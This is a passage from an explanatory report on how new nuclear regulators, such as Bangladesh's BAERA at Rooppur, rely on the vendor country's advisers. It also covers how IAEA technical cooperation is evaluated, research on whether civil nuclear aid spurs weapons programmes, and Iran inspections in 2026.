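Until 2013, Bangladesh's atomic energy commission, which now owns Rooppur, also regulated nuclear safety. The government then handed regulation to a new body, the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA).

*Russian consultant for Rooppur NPP* (Rahaman, 2018) reports that Rostechnadzor began advising Bangladesh in 2016. That June, BAERA issued the site licence, and days later the cabinet approved a draft agreement for $11.38 billion in Russian credit. BAERA licensed construction in November 2017.

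In April 2018 the science ministry asked a cabinet committee to approve the main advisory contract, a $120 million award to VO Safety without an open tender, for services up to 2026. The work included help with licensing, drafting regulations and guides, and checking equipment quality. The minister told Rahaman that the award followed the rules, and officials argued that it was wise to hire advisers from the country that made the reactor.

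The committee approved 13.54 billion taka, or about $160 million, over 11 years, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *Rostekhnadzor to consult Bangladesh*. The ministry's proposal also mentioned 2.42 billion taka for services up to 2018. If that was in addition to the $120 million, it would explain most of the difference between $120 million and $160 million.

BAERA's plan for building up its own capacity set aside most of its budget for foreign consultants. The Business Standard's *New nuke plant project proposes 77% for consultancy* puts the total at 17.1 billion taka, roughly $200 million. Russian consultants were to receive nearly 74% of it and Indian ones nearly 4%. Just over 1% was for sending as many as 150 officials to train in Russia and India. BAERA's chairman at the time defended the spending on consultants by saying it would remove the need for them in future.

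The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) describes the arrangement. When the plant's owner submitted a safety assessment, BAERA's staff reviewed it first, sometimes with help from Bangladeshi universities, and sent their comments to VO Safety. VO Safety then did its own review, and BAERA made the decision. VO Safety also checked pressure equipment during manufacture, and its seven representatives near the site joined inspections and taught BAERA's inspectors on the job. The IRRS reviewers singled out this teaching for praise.

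Bangladesh had trouble keeping the people it trained. BAERA had filled 147 of its 164 posts, but only 13 of the staff were inspectors for the power plant. It had recruited six inspectors for the plant in 2015, and by the end of 2022 only one still worked there. He had more than five years' experience when the IAEA team watched him on an inspection, while the colleagues inspecting with him had between seven months and two and a half years.

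BAERA has since licensed the first reactor in stages. It allowed fuel loading in April 2026, and the reactor began a self-sustaining nuclear reaction on 11 October. After the first trial connection to the grid in November, the operator needed BAERA's approval again before the next phase, according to World Nuclear News. The operator expects ten months of trials before regular supply at full power. Under the 2018 proposal, VO Safety's contract would end before the second reactor is finished, because the two governments now aim to complete both units in late 2027.

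### Russian reactors in Egypt and Türkiye

Egypt's purchase followed a similar pattern. In November 2015 the country agreed to buy four Russian reactors for El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast, with a $25 billion Russian loan covering 85% of the cost. The two countries' regulators also signed a memorandum on cooperation. Egypt's regulator licensed construction of the first reactor in June 2022 and of the fourth in August 2023. The four reactors share a design, so the first licence mattered most, and the regulator had to decide on it when it had the least experience with the design.

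Akkuyu in Türkiye differs because Rosatom owns the plant as well as building it. The regulators in Bangladesh and Egypt each oversee a domestic operator, while Türkiye's oversees a Russian-owned company, so any advice it takes from Russia concerns a plant in which the Russian state has a direct financial interest.

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

The UAE's order for Korean reactors at Barakah was worth $20 billion. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which does technical reviews for South Korea's nuclear safety commission, had already reviewed the design for a plant at home. Christer Viktorsson, who heads the UAE's regulator, FANR, said that Korean counterparts had "greatly supported" FANR's training of experts since the agency was founded, according to The Korea Times' *UAE eyes closer ties with Korea beyond Barakah nuclear plant* (2025). He now wants to work with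 the Koreans on new subjects, including AI tools for nuclear regulators.

The UAE depended less on the seller because it had also hired experienced regulators from elsewhere. Its nuclear regulator, FANR, has power over the plant's Korean staff. The Korean operating company KHNP agreed to supply 400 experts to support the plant until 2030, and they must pass FANR's examinations before operating it, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement assures Korean expert support for UAE plant operations*.

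Cooperation between the regulators has also helped trade. In January 2023 FANR and South Korea's safety commission agreed to handle nuclear export permits directly with each other. This should shorten approval by up to six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Achieves Nuclear Power Success in UAE*. Quicker export permits do not mean weaker safety reviews, but the agreement gave both agencies a role in trade as well as safety.

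A customer that relies on the seller's regulator also depends on how well that regulator works at home. In 2013 South Korea found that suppliers had forged test certificates for nuclear parts. Control cables at Shin-Kori 3, the reference plant for Barakah, failed a safety test, and the owner had to replace them. Korean oversight did catch the fault, but only after the cables were in the plant.

### Help that does not depend on a sale

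Some regulators and donors help newcomers whichever reactor they buy. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, runs the International Regulatory Development Partnership, which holds workshops on licensing and inspection for countries planning a first plant. A second NRC programme helps countries register and inspect radioactive sources. But American companies also sell reactors, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 gives the NRC a part in supporting their exports.

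The European Union started its nuclear safety aid in the former Soviet bloc and later extended it to other regions. The current program has a budget of €300 million for 2021 to 2027. In Belarus, EU-funded experts worked with the regulator while Rosatom was building the country's first nuclear plant, so the regulator's inspectors had advisers with no stake in the reactor sale.

This help provides much less per country than the seller's. The EU instrument averages about €43 million a year for all its partner countries, while VO Safety's contract for Bangladesh alone averages about $15 million a year. A workshop can teach an inspector to write a finding, but she may still need someone beside her who knows what a sound weld on that reactor looks like.

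### The conflict of interest

Suppose a Russian adviser notices a weakness in Rooppur's design. If the reference plant has the same feature, his objection casts doubt on a licence his own agency granted. It may also delay a project his government financed, and perhaps lose VO Safety its next foreign contract. Even an honest adviser might therefore give the design the benefit of the doubt.

But the adviser also has reasons to be strict. Russia has other reactor sales to protect, and Rostechnadzor's job at home is to find faults in Rosatom's work. A new regulator without such an adviser might not notice the weakness.

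Pressure from the customer's own government may be just as strong. BAERA belongs to the science ministry, which is also responsible for delivering Rooppur. The IAEA reviewers concluded that this arrangement did not meet the agency's requirement that regulators make independent decisions, and told the government to fix it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the project had fallen three years behind and used about 81% of its budget before the first reactor got its licence, so Bangladeshi ministers had their own reasons to want a quick approval.

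BAERA saw a conflict of interest mainly in private consultants, so for Rooppur it limited its outside advisers to foreign regulators and the Russian regulator's support company. This excludes consultants who also work for the builder, but still allows advisers whose government is selling the plant.

The reviewers worried about dependence, though they did not accuse VO Safety of bias. They found that BAERA relied heavily on Russian codes, had no written procedure for evaluating its adviser's work, and needed more expertise of its own to understand the advice it was getting. Bangladesh's main safety rules dated from 1997, and BAERA had drafted several replacements but enacted none, so it used the Russian codes to cover what its own rules lacked.

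### Whether trained regulators say no

BAERA has made demands of its own. While reviewing the site, its staff saw that the river beside the plant could change course over the plant's lifetime, and they required a barrier. When the ground under the reactors needed strengthening, BAERA consulted foreign and Bangladeshi experts, then made the owner verify the result with core samples, soil tests and long-term monitoring. It has issued several enforcement notices to the owner since 2016.

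In April 2026 BAERA delayed fuel loading at Rooppur over fire safety. Bangladesh's prime minister and Vladimir Putin were due to join the launch by video on 7 April, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Fuel Loading at Rooppur Nuclear Plant Delayed Over Fire Safety Licensing Issues* (2026), but BAERA withheld the licence until 16 April. The Daily Star's *Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant gets commissioning license for first unit's fuel loading* calls the faults minor. Even so, BAERA showed some independence by delaying a launch that two national leaders were due to join.

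The delay is weaker evidence of BAERA's independence from Russia. According to The New Nation, the inspectors who had made 257 observations at the plant the previous November included Russian officials, so the Russian side may well have wanted the faults fixed too. Stronger evidence would be BAERA rejecting something that VO Safety had approved, but none of these cases clearly shows that.

BAERA told the IAEA team that no licence holder had ever contested its findings strongly enough to lead to an appeal. That could mean either that its demands were reasonable or that it avoided making unwelcome ones.

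Other customers have also rejected work or made the builder wait. Turkish newspapers reported in 2019 that the country's regulator had found cracks in the foundation of Akkuyu's first reactor, and that the builder had to break up the damaged concrete and pour it again. FANR delayed Barakah's first operating licence, largely because the operator was not ready. These regulators could enforce standards on site, but it is easier to reject cracked concrete or an unprepared operator than a design that the seller's own regulator has approved.

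### Safeguards for the customer

A second adviser from another country gives the regulator something to compare with the seller's advice. Bangladesh took advice from India's regulator, but the planned budget for Russian consultants was about 20 times the budget for Indian ones. India was also due to train people for Rooppur's construction and maintenance, so it was not fully independent of the project. A second adviser is most useful when it reviews the hardest parts of the design before seeing the first adviser's conclusions, and even a small contract can pay for such a review.

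The regulator also needs a budget that does not depend on the reactor contract. BAERA gets about 60% of its ordinary funds from licence fees and 40% from the government, which pays separately for the capacity-building project. This is better than letting the vendor pay, but BAERA still has to submit its budget through the ministry that is building the plant. Parliament could instead approve several years of funding at once and reserve some of it for inspectors' salaries. Otherwise BAERA's trained staff may leave, and it may have to keep renewing the adviser's contract.

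IAEA standards allow a regulator to take advice from the seller's side when no one else has the necessary knowledge, provided that the regulator carefully checks the advice for conflicts of interest. The regulator could require the adviser to disclose any work for the vendor, and have its own staff write down why they accept or reject each major recommendation. This takes time, but it also shows whether the staff understand the advice.

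Publishing those reasons would let outside engineers check them. A regulator can withhold the details that must stay secret to protect the plant from sabotage or the vendor's designs from competitors, and publish the rest. In 2022 BAERA gave the public little information and had no process for announcing enforcement actions. It could start by publishing which of the 257 observations at Rooppur were serious and how the operator dealt with them.

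## What evaluations of technical cooperation can and cannot show

The IAEA publishes how many people it trains each year and how much it spends, but evaluators have yet to measure how much safer its technical cooperation programme makes countries. The agency's own staff have done much of the evaluation. The main outside reviews come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress. GAO examined whether projects worked and whether American money was reaching hostile governments, so safety was only one of its subjects.

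### Forty reports and four files

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) examined 40 reports by the programme's evaluation section and summaries of four internal audits, covering 1985 to 1996. Most did not assess what the projects had achieved, and the IAEA had set no criteria for success or failure. Fewer than half of the 40 reports were evaluations, and the rest listed the projects that particular countries had received. Evaluators seldom visited those countries because they had too little travel money. The IAEA spent 1% of the programme's resources on evaluation, and several large donors wanted to keep it at that level.

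The auditors also read the files of four completed or cancelled projects, in Iran, North Korea, Bulgaria and Egypt, and found nothing in them about accomplishments. Four files are a tiny sample of more than 1,000 projects, but IAEA officials told GAO that they had never prepared a comprehensive report on the accomplishments of the programme, which began in 1958 and had provided about $800 million in assistance by the time of the audit.

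The IAEA's evaluators were sometimes critical when they did look at performance. In 1993 they reported that poor planning had caused problems and delays in 30% of the projects they had reviewed since 1988. Some nuclear physics projects in Africa had no clear benefit for the host country, and some research reactor work was too ambitious for local resources.

The IAEA replied that it had concentrated on carrying out projects efficiently and had started designing them around their effects on users only in 1993. It said that expecting impact studies of older projects was unrealistic. That is a fair defence of the older projects, but progress on the newer ones was slow. In 1996 the agency told its Board that only 25% of the 90 projects it had monitored that year had clearly defined outcomes. Evaluators would have had no clear standard for judging whether the rest had succeeded.

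Donors' motives may help explain why they tolerated this. A State Department document called support for technical cooperation the "price tag" for safeguards, and officials from Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan broadly shared that view. A donor that pays mainly to keep countries under inspection gets what it wants if the recipient is satisfied, even if the project improves nothing.

### The safety question GAO had to drop

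GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) was meant to assess how much a sample of projects had improved the safety and security of nuclear installations. The IAEA did not let the auditors interview the officials in charge, so they dropped the question. Interviews would not have settled it anyway, because the auditors had picked the projects by judgement rather than at random, and the officials would have been assessing their own work.

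GAO established that the IAEA had not revised the programme's performance measures since 2002. Those measures left out effects such as additional cancer patients treated or new safety regulations issued. The IAEA's internal auditor had also reported that the programme lacked suitable indicators. The agency did not routinely check whether countries kept projects going after its help ended, and tracked former fellows only through occasional surveys.

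The IAEA gave technical comments on a summary of the facts. The State Department agreed with seven of GAO's ten recommendations and took no position on the other three. It strongly opposed a separate proposal that Congress consider withholding money for projects in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

Two years later, the title of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), testimony on the same recommendations, included the words "More Progress Needed". The record since then is mixed:

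- **Screening for weapons risks.** The US government carried out this recommendation from 1997 by setting up a joint review of project proposals by several agencies.
- **Collecting contributions.** Members that paid nothing into the TCF fell from 58% for 1996 to about 32% for 2007 and 28% for 2024. Most of the improvement therefore came before GAO recommended stronger collection in 2009.
- **Ending help to rich countries.** GAO wanted criteria for moving high-income countries out of the programme. In 2024 the IAEA was still billing Bahrain and Brunei for their part of the cost of national projects, so at least some rich countries remain in it.
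- **Better indicators.** The IAEA was still working on these in 2026.

### What the auditors in Vienna check

The IAEA's Office of Internal Oversight Services reviews the programme every year. Its findings have been both favourable, as in its 2004 evaluation of the Model Project, and critical. The office has better access than GAO had, but it reports to the Director General, whose programme it reviews.

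The IAEA's External Auditor is currently the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. For 2025 the auditor gave the agency's accounts an unqualified opinion, and the agency accepted all the audit recommendations, according to the EU (2026). An unqualified opinion means that the accounts fairly present the agency's finances. It does not show whether the inspectors the IAEA trained are still in their jobs. The auditor also makes recommendations on performance, which can improve how the agency manages projects, but measuring radiation safety in 150 countries would be a much larger job.

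Academic researchers could do that job, but they have focused more on whether nuclear aid helped countries seek weapons than on whether it made hospitals safer.

### A record year for payments

The rate of attainment reached a record 99.6% in 2025. The highest rate in the previous ten years was 98.7%, in 2017, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024 Supplement* (2025). The rate tracks money coming in and does not measure what the money achieved.

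The implementation rate compares what the IAEA has spent or committed with the budget for the year. According to the IAEA, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that the rate was 86% in 2024, slightly higher than in 2023.

The implementation rate is the share of the budget that has been spent or committed. A low rate can be a useful warning that procurement has stalled, but a high rate is not evidence of safety. Suppose the IAEA budgets €200,000 to train four inspectors in Norvia and buy them radiation meters. Once it has paid for the courses and ordered the meters, the rate is 100%, even if the meters are still in a warehouse. The rate stays at 100% if two of the inspectors then leave and the others never visit a hospital. If the IAEA got the same training for half the price, the rate would be lower.

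Governments differ on whether the programme needs better measures. In June 2026 the EU (2026) noted the agency's efforts to assess results with "verifiable and transparent indicators". At the same meeting the G-77 and China called the existing 1979 criteria for screening, carrying out and evaluating projects "sufficient and effective". Recipients have some reason to be wary of better measures, since a donor could cite a poor result as a reason to refuse the next project. But without measured results, recipients find it harder to show that the programme deserves the larger budget they want.

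### Courses and laws as results

The IAEA rightly calls experts sent and courses held "outputs". Such counts measure how active the programme is and can't show that it works, though governments use them that way. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna reported 232 national and 56 regional projects active in Asia and the Pacific at the end of 2025.

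A training course makes patients safer only if the inspector goes home, stays in the job, visits hospitals, notices faults and gets them corrected. An evaluator can count any of these steps, but the later ones are more informative. Counting new regulations, GAO's example, measures too early a step, because in the Model Project far more countries had laws than working inspections. The number of serious faults that hospitals corrected within 90 days of an inspection would be a better measure, though a regulator could improve its score by looking only for easy faults.

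### Governments that grade themselves

The IAEA's purchase rule gives governments a reason to overstate the quality of their safety systems when they report to the agency. IAEA staff can question the governments' answers, but they cannot visit every hospital those answers describe.

Honest reporting can mislead too. Suppose Norvia's regulator has never inspected a clinic and believes its list of 40 sources is complete. After training, its inspectors visit every clinic and cannot find six of the sources. Norvia now reports a worse inventory, although it is safer because somebody is looking for them. An evaluator who took the reports at face value would conclude the training had done harm.

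### Countries that choose to take part

Governments choose whether to build a regulator with IAEA help. Those that commit to it are probably more interested in safety than those that refuse, and might have improved anyway. Suppose that, without any help, 60% of willing governments and 30% of reluctant ones would set up working inspections within six years. If only willing governments join a programme, the share of members with working inspections will be 30 percentage points higher than the share of non-members, even if the programme has no effect.

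The opposite bias is also possible. The IAEA invited countries into the Model Project because they had known weaknesses, so comparing them with countries that never needed help would make the project look less effective than it was. Comparing the same countries before and after avoids both problems, but the measured effect then includes improvements that would have happened over those ten years anyway.

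### Several donors at once

Bangladesh's nuclear regulator has received help from the IAEA, Russia and India. Other countries get help with their registers of radioactive sources from the US nuclear regulator or the European Union. If a country's inspections rise from none to 60 a year after the IAEA supplies software, the United States trains the inspectors and the country's own parliament raises their pay, each of the three can claim credit for all 60 inspections.

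It may not make sense to divide the credit between the training and the pay rise. The training might have been wasted without the pay rise, and the pay rise alone might have kept people who did not know how to inspect. An evaluator could learn which kind of help mattered only if some countries received one without the other. GAO notes that even within the IAEA's programme, nobody can tell which projects a donor's payment to the Technical Cooperation Fund supported.

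### Accidents are too rare to count

The obvious test of a safety programme, whether accidents fall, is unreliable for radiation safety because serious accidents are so rare that chance can hide even a large effect.

Suppose 50 countries would together expect 10 serious accidents in ten years without help, and five if help halved the risk. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, five or fewer would still occur about 7% of the time without help. So even if the countries received help and had exactly five accidents, a sceptic could reasonably attribute the result to luck.

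Researchers often want that chance to be below 5%, which here means seeing four accidents or fewer. Even a programme that halved the risk would fail this test 56% of the time.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the evaluator knows the countries would have had 10 accidents without help. In practice, an evaluator would need to compare them with another 50 countries that received no help. If those countries had 10 accidents and the helped countries had five, a split at least that favourable to the programme would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

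If the accident rate is known, studying 100 assisted countries, or 50 for 20 years, raises the chance of detecting a halved risk from 44% to 79%. Studying 150 countries raises it to 92%, but the whole technical cooperation programme is roughly that size, so hardly any countries would be left for comparison. The hypothetical accident rate used here is also high, which makes a reduction in risk easier to detect. From 1945 to 1987, the IAEA counted only four accidents worldwide in which lost or removed sources killed members of the public.

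Evaluators therefore need to count something more common than accidents, such as missing radioactive sources. Suppose they look for 400 sources in countries that received help and 400 in similar countries that did not, and find 20 missing in the first group and 40 in the second. If each loss were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Real losses cluster, since one careless regulator can lose track of many sources, so the evaluators would need to sample more countries to be equally sure.

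### A design that could show more

A funder that cannot help every country at once can estimate the effect of its help by choosing at random which countries go first. Suppose 40 governments apply for help with their regulators and the funder has staff for 20. It draws lots, helps 20 now and promises to start with the others in three years. Because all 40 volunteered, the two groups don't differ in their willingness to take part, and other donors' projects should be spread fairly evenly between them. If 14 of the first 20 have working inspections after three years and only seven of those still waiting do, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

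The Model Project also took countries in waves, but the order was not random, so its early and late entrants may have differed from the start. The serious objection to a lottery is that people in the second group could be hurt while they wait, though most countries would have waited under the Model Project's original plan too. A country with a known emergency, such as a missing radiotherapy source, should get help at once and be left out of the comparison.

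In both groups, outside evaluators should inspect sources chosen at random. They should draw the sample from manufacturers' export records as well as the national register, which may omit sources the regulator has forgotten. At each site they would check whether the source is there, whether its shielding works and when an inspector last came. They could then compare their findings with what governments had reported, and use the differences to correct the figures for countries they did not visit.

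This need not be very expensive. The programme had €135.4 million in new resources in 2024, and the 1% that the IAEA once spent on evaluation would be about €1.35 million. If inspecting a sample of sites cost €30,000 per country, the agency could pay for inspections in 45 countries a year by stopping its other evaluations. Doubling the share to 2% would pay for both.

The evaluators would also have to return after the project ends. The source in Goiânia became dangerous about 14 years after it arrived, so a check at the end of a four-year project would have found nothing wrong. Every few years, a funder could confirm the location of each source it supplied, until somebody disposes of it. It could also ask the regulator after two, five and ten years which of its trained inspectors were still on the payroll. Asking the regulator would avoid the low response rate of the IAEA's email survey of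 fellows.

Evaluation depends on access. When GAO asked for project files in the 1990s, the IAEA treated the information as the recipient government's property and could not release it without that government's formal consent. A funder should therefore write follow-up visits, and the right to publish the findings, into the agreement the government signs before the equipment arrives.

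## Whether nuclear assistance helped countries seek weapons

Researchers disagree about whether civil nuclear aid spreads weapons. Some have found that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme, while others have found no link or that they were less likely to. The answer depends largely on which kinds of aid are counted and on whether the countries that asked for it already wanted a bomb.

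A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which enrichment plants make, or plutonium, which reprocessing plants extract from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant can also be part of the civil nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to storing waste. A government can therefore learn a good deal about making bomb material while preparing to generate electricity. It learns very little about this from treating tumours or controlling tsetse flies, which are more typical of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

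### What the statistical studies found

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own projects in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They separated fuel-cycle projects from the rest of the programme and compared the help countries had received with their decisions about weapons since 1972. They found that fuel-cycle help was a statistically significant factor in decisions to seek weapons, and that its effect was substantial.

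Even a large effect of this kind leaves the risk for a single country low. Suppose a typical country has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and fuel-cycle help triples that chance. More than 99% of countries that received the help would still not start one that year.

Matthew Fuhrmann argues more broadly in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that ordinary civil nuclear help, including reactors and training, makes a weapons programme more likely, especially if the country later faces a military threat. The help lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so a leader who had no plans to build one may be tempted when a neighbour becomes dangerous. The book covers more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of governments, but counting agreements is a crude way to measure help, since some led to a reactor and others to very little.

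In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig looked only at what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. His result is the easiest of the three to believe, because an enrichment plant can make bomb material directly, while a power reactor's operators would need several more steps.

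### Countries that already wanted a bomb

Assistance may encourage weapons programmes, but the causation may also run the other way, because a government considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for help with enrichment or reactors. Fuhrmann recognised this problem himself, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation*.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries are secretly interested in a bomb, and 40% of those will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. Half of the interested countries ask for fuel-cycle help, but only one in eight of the others do:

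| | Received fuel-cycle help | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20 | 80 |
| Already interested in a bomb | 10 | 10 |
| Started a weapons programme | 4 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

The countries that received help are four times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect at all.

Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only help that came before a weapons programme began, and by controlling for wealth and military rivalries. But a government may be interested in weapons for years before it starts a recognisable programme, and it will try to hide that interest. Brown and Kaplow's design cannot rule out such early interest. The main strength of their study is that it separates fuel-cycle projects from others, but those are also the projects that a government interested in weapons would be most likely to request.

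There are also so few cases that reclassifying a handful can change the result. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that governments keep weapons programmes secret, so researchers are unsure which countries had one and when. In the example above, if historians decided that two of the four programmes in the first group were purely civil and discovered two more in the second, the rates would become 10% and 7.5%, and most of the gap would disappear.

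Re-analyses have produced conflicting results. Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step towards weapons in a given year if it has not already done so. Hymans (2011) explains in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that Bleek's results supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann. In some of Bleek's models, countries with more civil help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek doubted that the help was the cause and suspected a missing variable. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously, suggesting that many recipients were too badly organised to use the help they were given.

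In 2016, Mark Bell tested the wider literature on why countries seek weapons. He varied the combinations of factors in the models and checked whether patterns in one set of cases could predict others. He found no factor that consistently explained or predicted the spread of nuclear weapons. Other specialists replied that most of the field already knew how limited the statistics were.

These criticisms weaken Fuhrmann's general claim more than the narrower claims about enrichment and reprocessing, because the narrower claims have a clear physical explanation. The criticisms do not show that fuel-cycle help is harmless.

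### When scientists leave

Hymans argues that civil cooperation can damage a weapons programme. Suppliers often hold back the practical knowledge that comes from experience, and a badly run agency may learn only how to operate the equipment it has bought. Most studies instead assume that the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives. Cooperation also helps foreign laboratories find and recruit the recipient's best scientists.

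He explains the effect on those who stay with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between loyalty, voice and exit:

- **Loyalty** means accepting the organisation as it is. This becomes more costly for a scientist with an international reputation, because secret weapons work produces few publications and foreign colleagues disapprove of it.
- **Voice** means complaining. Scientists with foreign contacts are more willing to criticise their bosses, partly because they have somewhere to go if the bosses retaliate.
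- **Exit** means leaving the programme or the country. Foreign contacts make it easier to find another job, and a prominent scientist who leaves may take others along.

Managers may respond by distrusting their best people and encouraging colleagues to inform on them. That is especially harmful in a weapons programme, which depends on large teams of specialists who trust one another.

Hymans tests this on Yugoslavia under President Josip Broz Tito. The country received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from American, European and Soviet sources when controls were minimal. In 1964 an official US estimate listed it among 11 countries that could make nuclear weapons, or soon could, if they chose to. Researchers agree in their datasets that it did weapons-related work for years. But its scientists increasingly complained or left, and the programme collapsed. Hymans concludes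 that the scientists' foreign ties hastened the collapse.

He calls Yugoslavia a hard test of his theory because the country was fairly strong and received so much help. But it was an easy test in one respect, because its scientists could realistically leave. From the 1960s Yugoslavia let its citizens work abroad much more freely than other communist states did. North Korean scientists could not leave. Their country sent people to train at a Soviet-bloc nuclear institute and received IAEA assistance before leaving the agency in 1994, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

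Hymans accepts that the effect varies. Large countries such as India and China can lose some scientists and still have enough, and an emigrant may come back, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did. He worked in the Netherlands, took centrifuge secrets home to Pakistan and later sold the technology to other countries. Cooperation can weaken a weapons programme, as it did in Yugoslavia, but a single case is not enough to establish how often this happens.

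There is also little sign that the IAEA's modern training leads experts to emigrate. Most former fellows who answered the agency's survey still lived in the countries they had applied from, although the low response rate makes this uncertain. If the training did lead experts to emigrate, their countries would probably lose safety inspectors as well as potential weapons scientists.

### India, South Korea and Brazil

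India is the clearest case of civil nuclear help contributing to a bomb. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. The governments arranged this between themselves, outside the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but did not have to accept international inspection of it. In 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

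Civil nuclear assistance can also give suppliers influence, as it did in South Korea. The country began exploring nuclear weapons development in the early 1970s and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civil reactors and to reconsider the two countries' alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975 and later became a reactor exporter with no nuclear weapons.

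This fits Miller's argument in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more technically able to build weapons. But foreign governments also watch such a programme closely, and a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator whom Miller quotes, considered energy programmes the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". South Korea's route was neither quick nor cheap, but its alliance with the United States probably mattered at least as much as its reactors.

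Brazil received more sensitive help. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply it with reactors as well as enrichment and reprocessing technology. The German enrichment method worked poorly, and the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in a separate, secret programme. After military rule ended, Brazil changed course, agreeing to mutual inspections with Argentina in 1991 and joining the NPT in 1998. It still enriches uranium, under IAEA safeguards. Brazil therefore kept the skill after it lost interest in weapons, and its neighbours now rely for protection on a political decision that inspectors can check.

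### How the IAEA screens projects

The agency's 1979 rules require safeguards on help in four sensitive fields, including enrichment and reprocessing. GAO reported in 2009 that the list left out some knowledge useful for weapons. Experience with civil power reactors might help a country design a reactor to produce plutonium for weapons. Hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, can serve both medical and military work, so a reviewer needs the technical details to judge a request for one.

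American reviewers seldom had those details. Between 1998 and 2006, the US Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 project proposals, but they saw only the title of 1,519 (97%). They flagged 43 as posing some potential risk or needing more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those. A flag did not mean a project was dangerous. The State Department could document its response to only one of the 43, so nobody outside the department could tell whether it had resolved the concerns about the other 42.

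The documented case was Iran's 2006 request for help with a heavy water reactor at Arak, under a project titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, though reactors of this type can be a good source of plutonium for weapons. IAEA staff approved the project for funding, but the Board of Governors refused it after the United States and other members objected.

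Arak makes it hard to justify exempting safety projects from scrutiny, because safety advice can help a country finish a reactor that produces plutonium. Other safety advice, such as how to shield a hospital's radiation source, does not help anyone make plutonium, so a reviewer has to look at the installation the advice is for.

Since 2004, the IAEA's Safeguards Department, which runs the inspections, has also reviewed proposals and all the purchases that projects request. This could be a much better check than an American review of titles, because the department sees the equipment lists. But the agency keeps the results confidential and would not even tell GAO how many proposals had raised concerns.

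### Aid to countries under suspicion

From 1997 to 2007, the programme provided $55.7 million to four countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Iran received $15.6 million, Syria $14.5 million, Cuba $13.7 million and Sudan $11.9 million. The 111 projects ranged from medicine and crops to nuclear power. Iran's share averages about $1.4 million a year, which could train many engineers but would not pay for an enrichment plant.

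The State Department told GAO that none of the projects in these countries had been shown to contribute to weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that the department knew too little about the projects to be completely confident that none had contributed. Reviewers had seen mostly project titles, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

Three IAEA projects in Iran concerned the operation and maintenance of its nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The State Department concluded in 2007 that responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters, would have refused to transfer the same technology directly.

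The IAEA continued to aid countries under suspicion. Its Board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but the agency restricted its projects there only in February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted. The Board approved a nuclear power study for Syria in November 2008, while inspectors were investigating whether the country had secretly built a reactor. The United States thought the approval inappropriate but did not block it, after the agency promised to monitor the project closely.

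IAEA officials said the agency's Statute gave them no power to limit a particular country's assistance on their own. The head of the technical cooperation programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. Treating members equally helps keep them in the system, but it makes suspending aid slow.

There is little sign that the programme supplied the central parts of Iran's or Syria's suspected weapons work. Iran got its early centrifuge designs from Khan's network, and US intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped Syria with the reactor. People trained through IAEA projects could still have made a smaller contribution. Of the 1,022 IAEA fellows who studied in the United States from 1997 to 2007, 23 came from countries outside the NPT or on the terrorism list. These 23 studied subjects such as insects, soil and nuclear medicine,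 but also analytical nuclear physics.

### Inspections in Iran in late 2026

Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Inspectors have since visited only the undamaged Bushehr plant, most recently on 12–15 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The largest gap in verification is Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has been unable to verify the stock since the June 2025 attacks.

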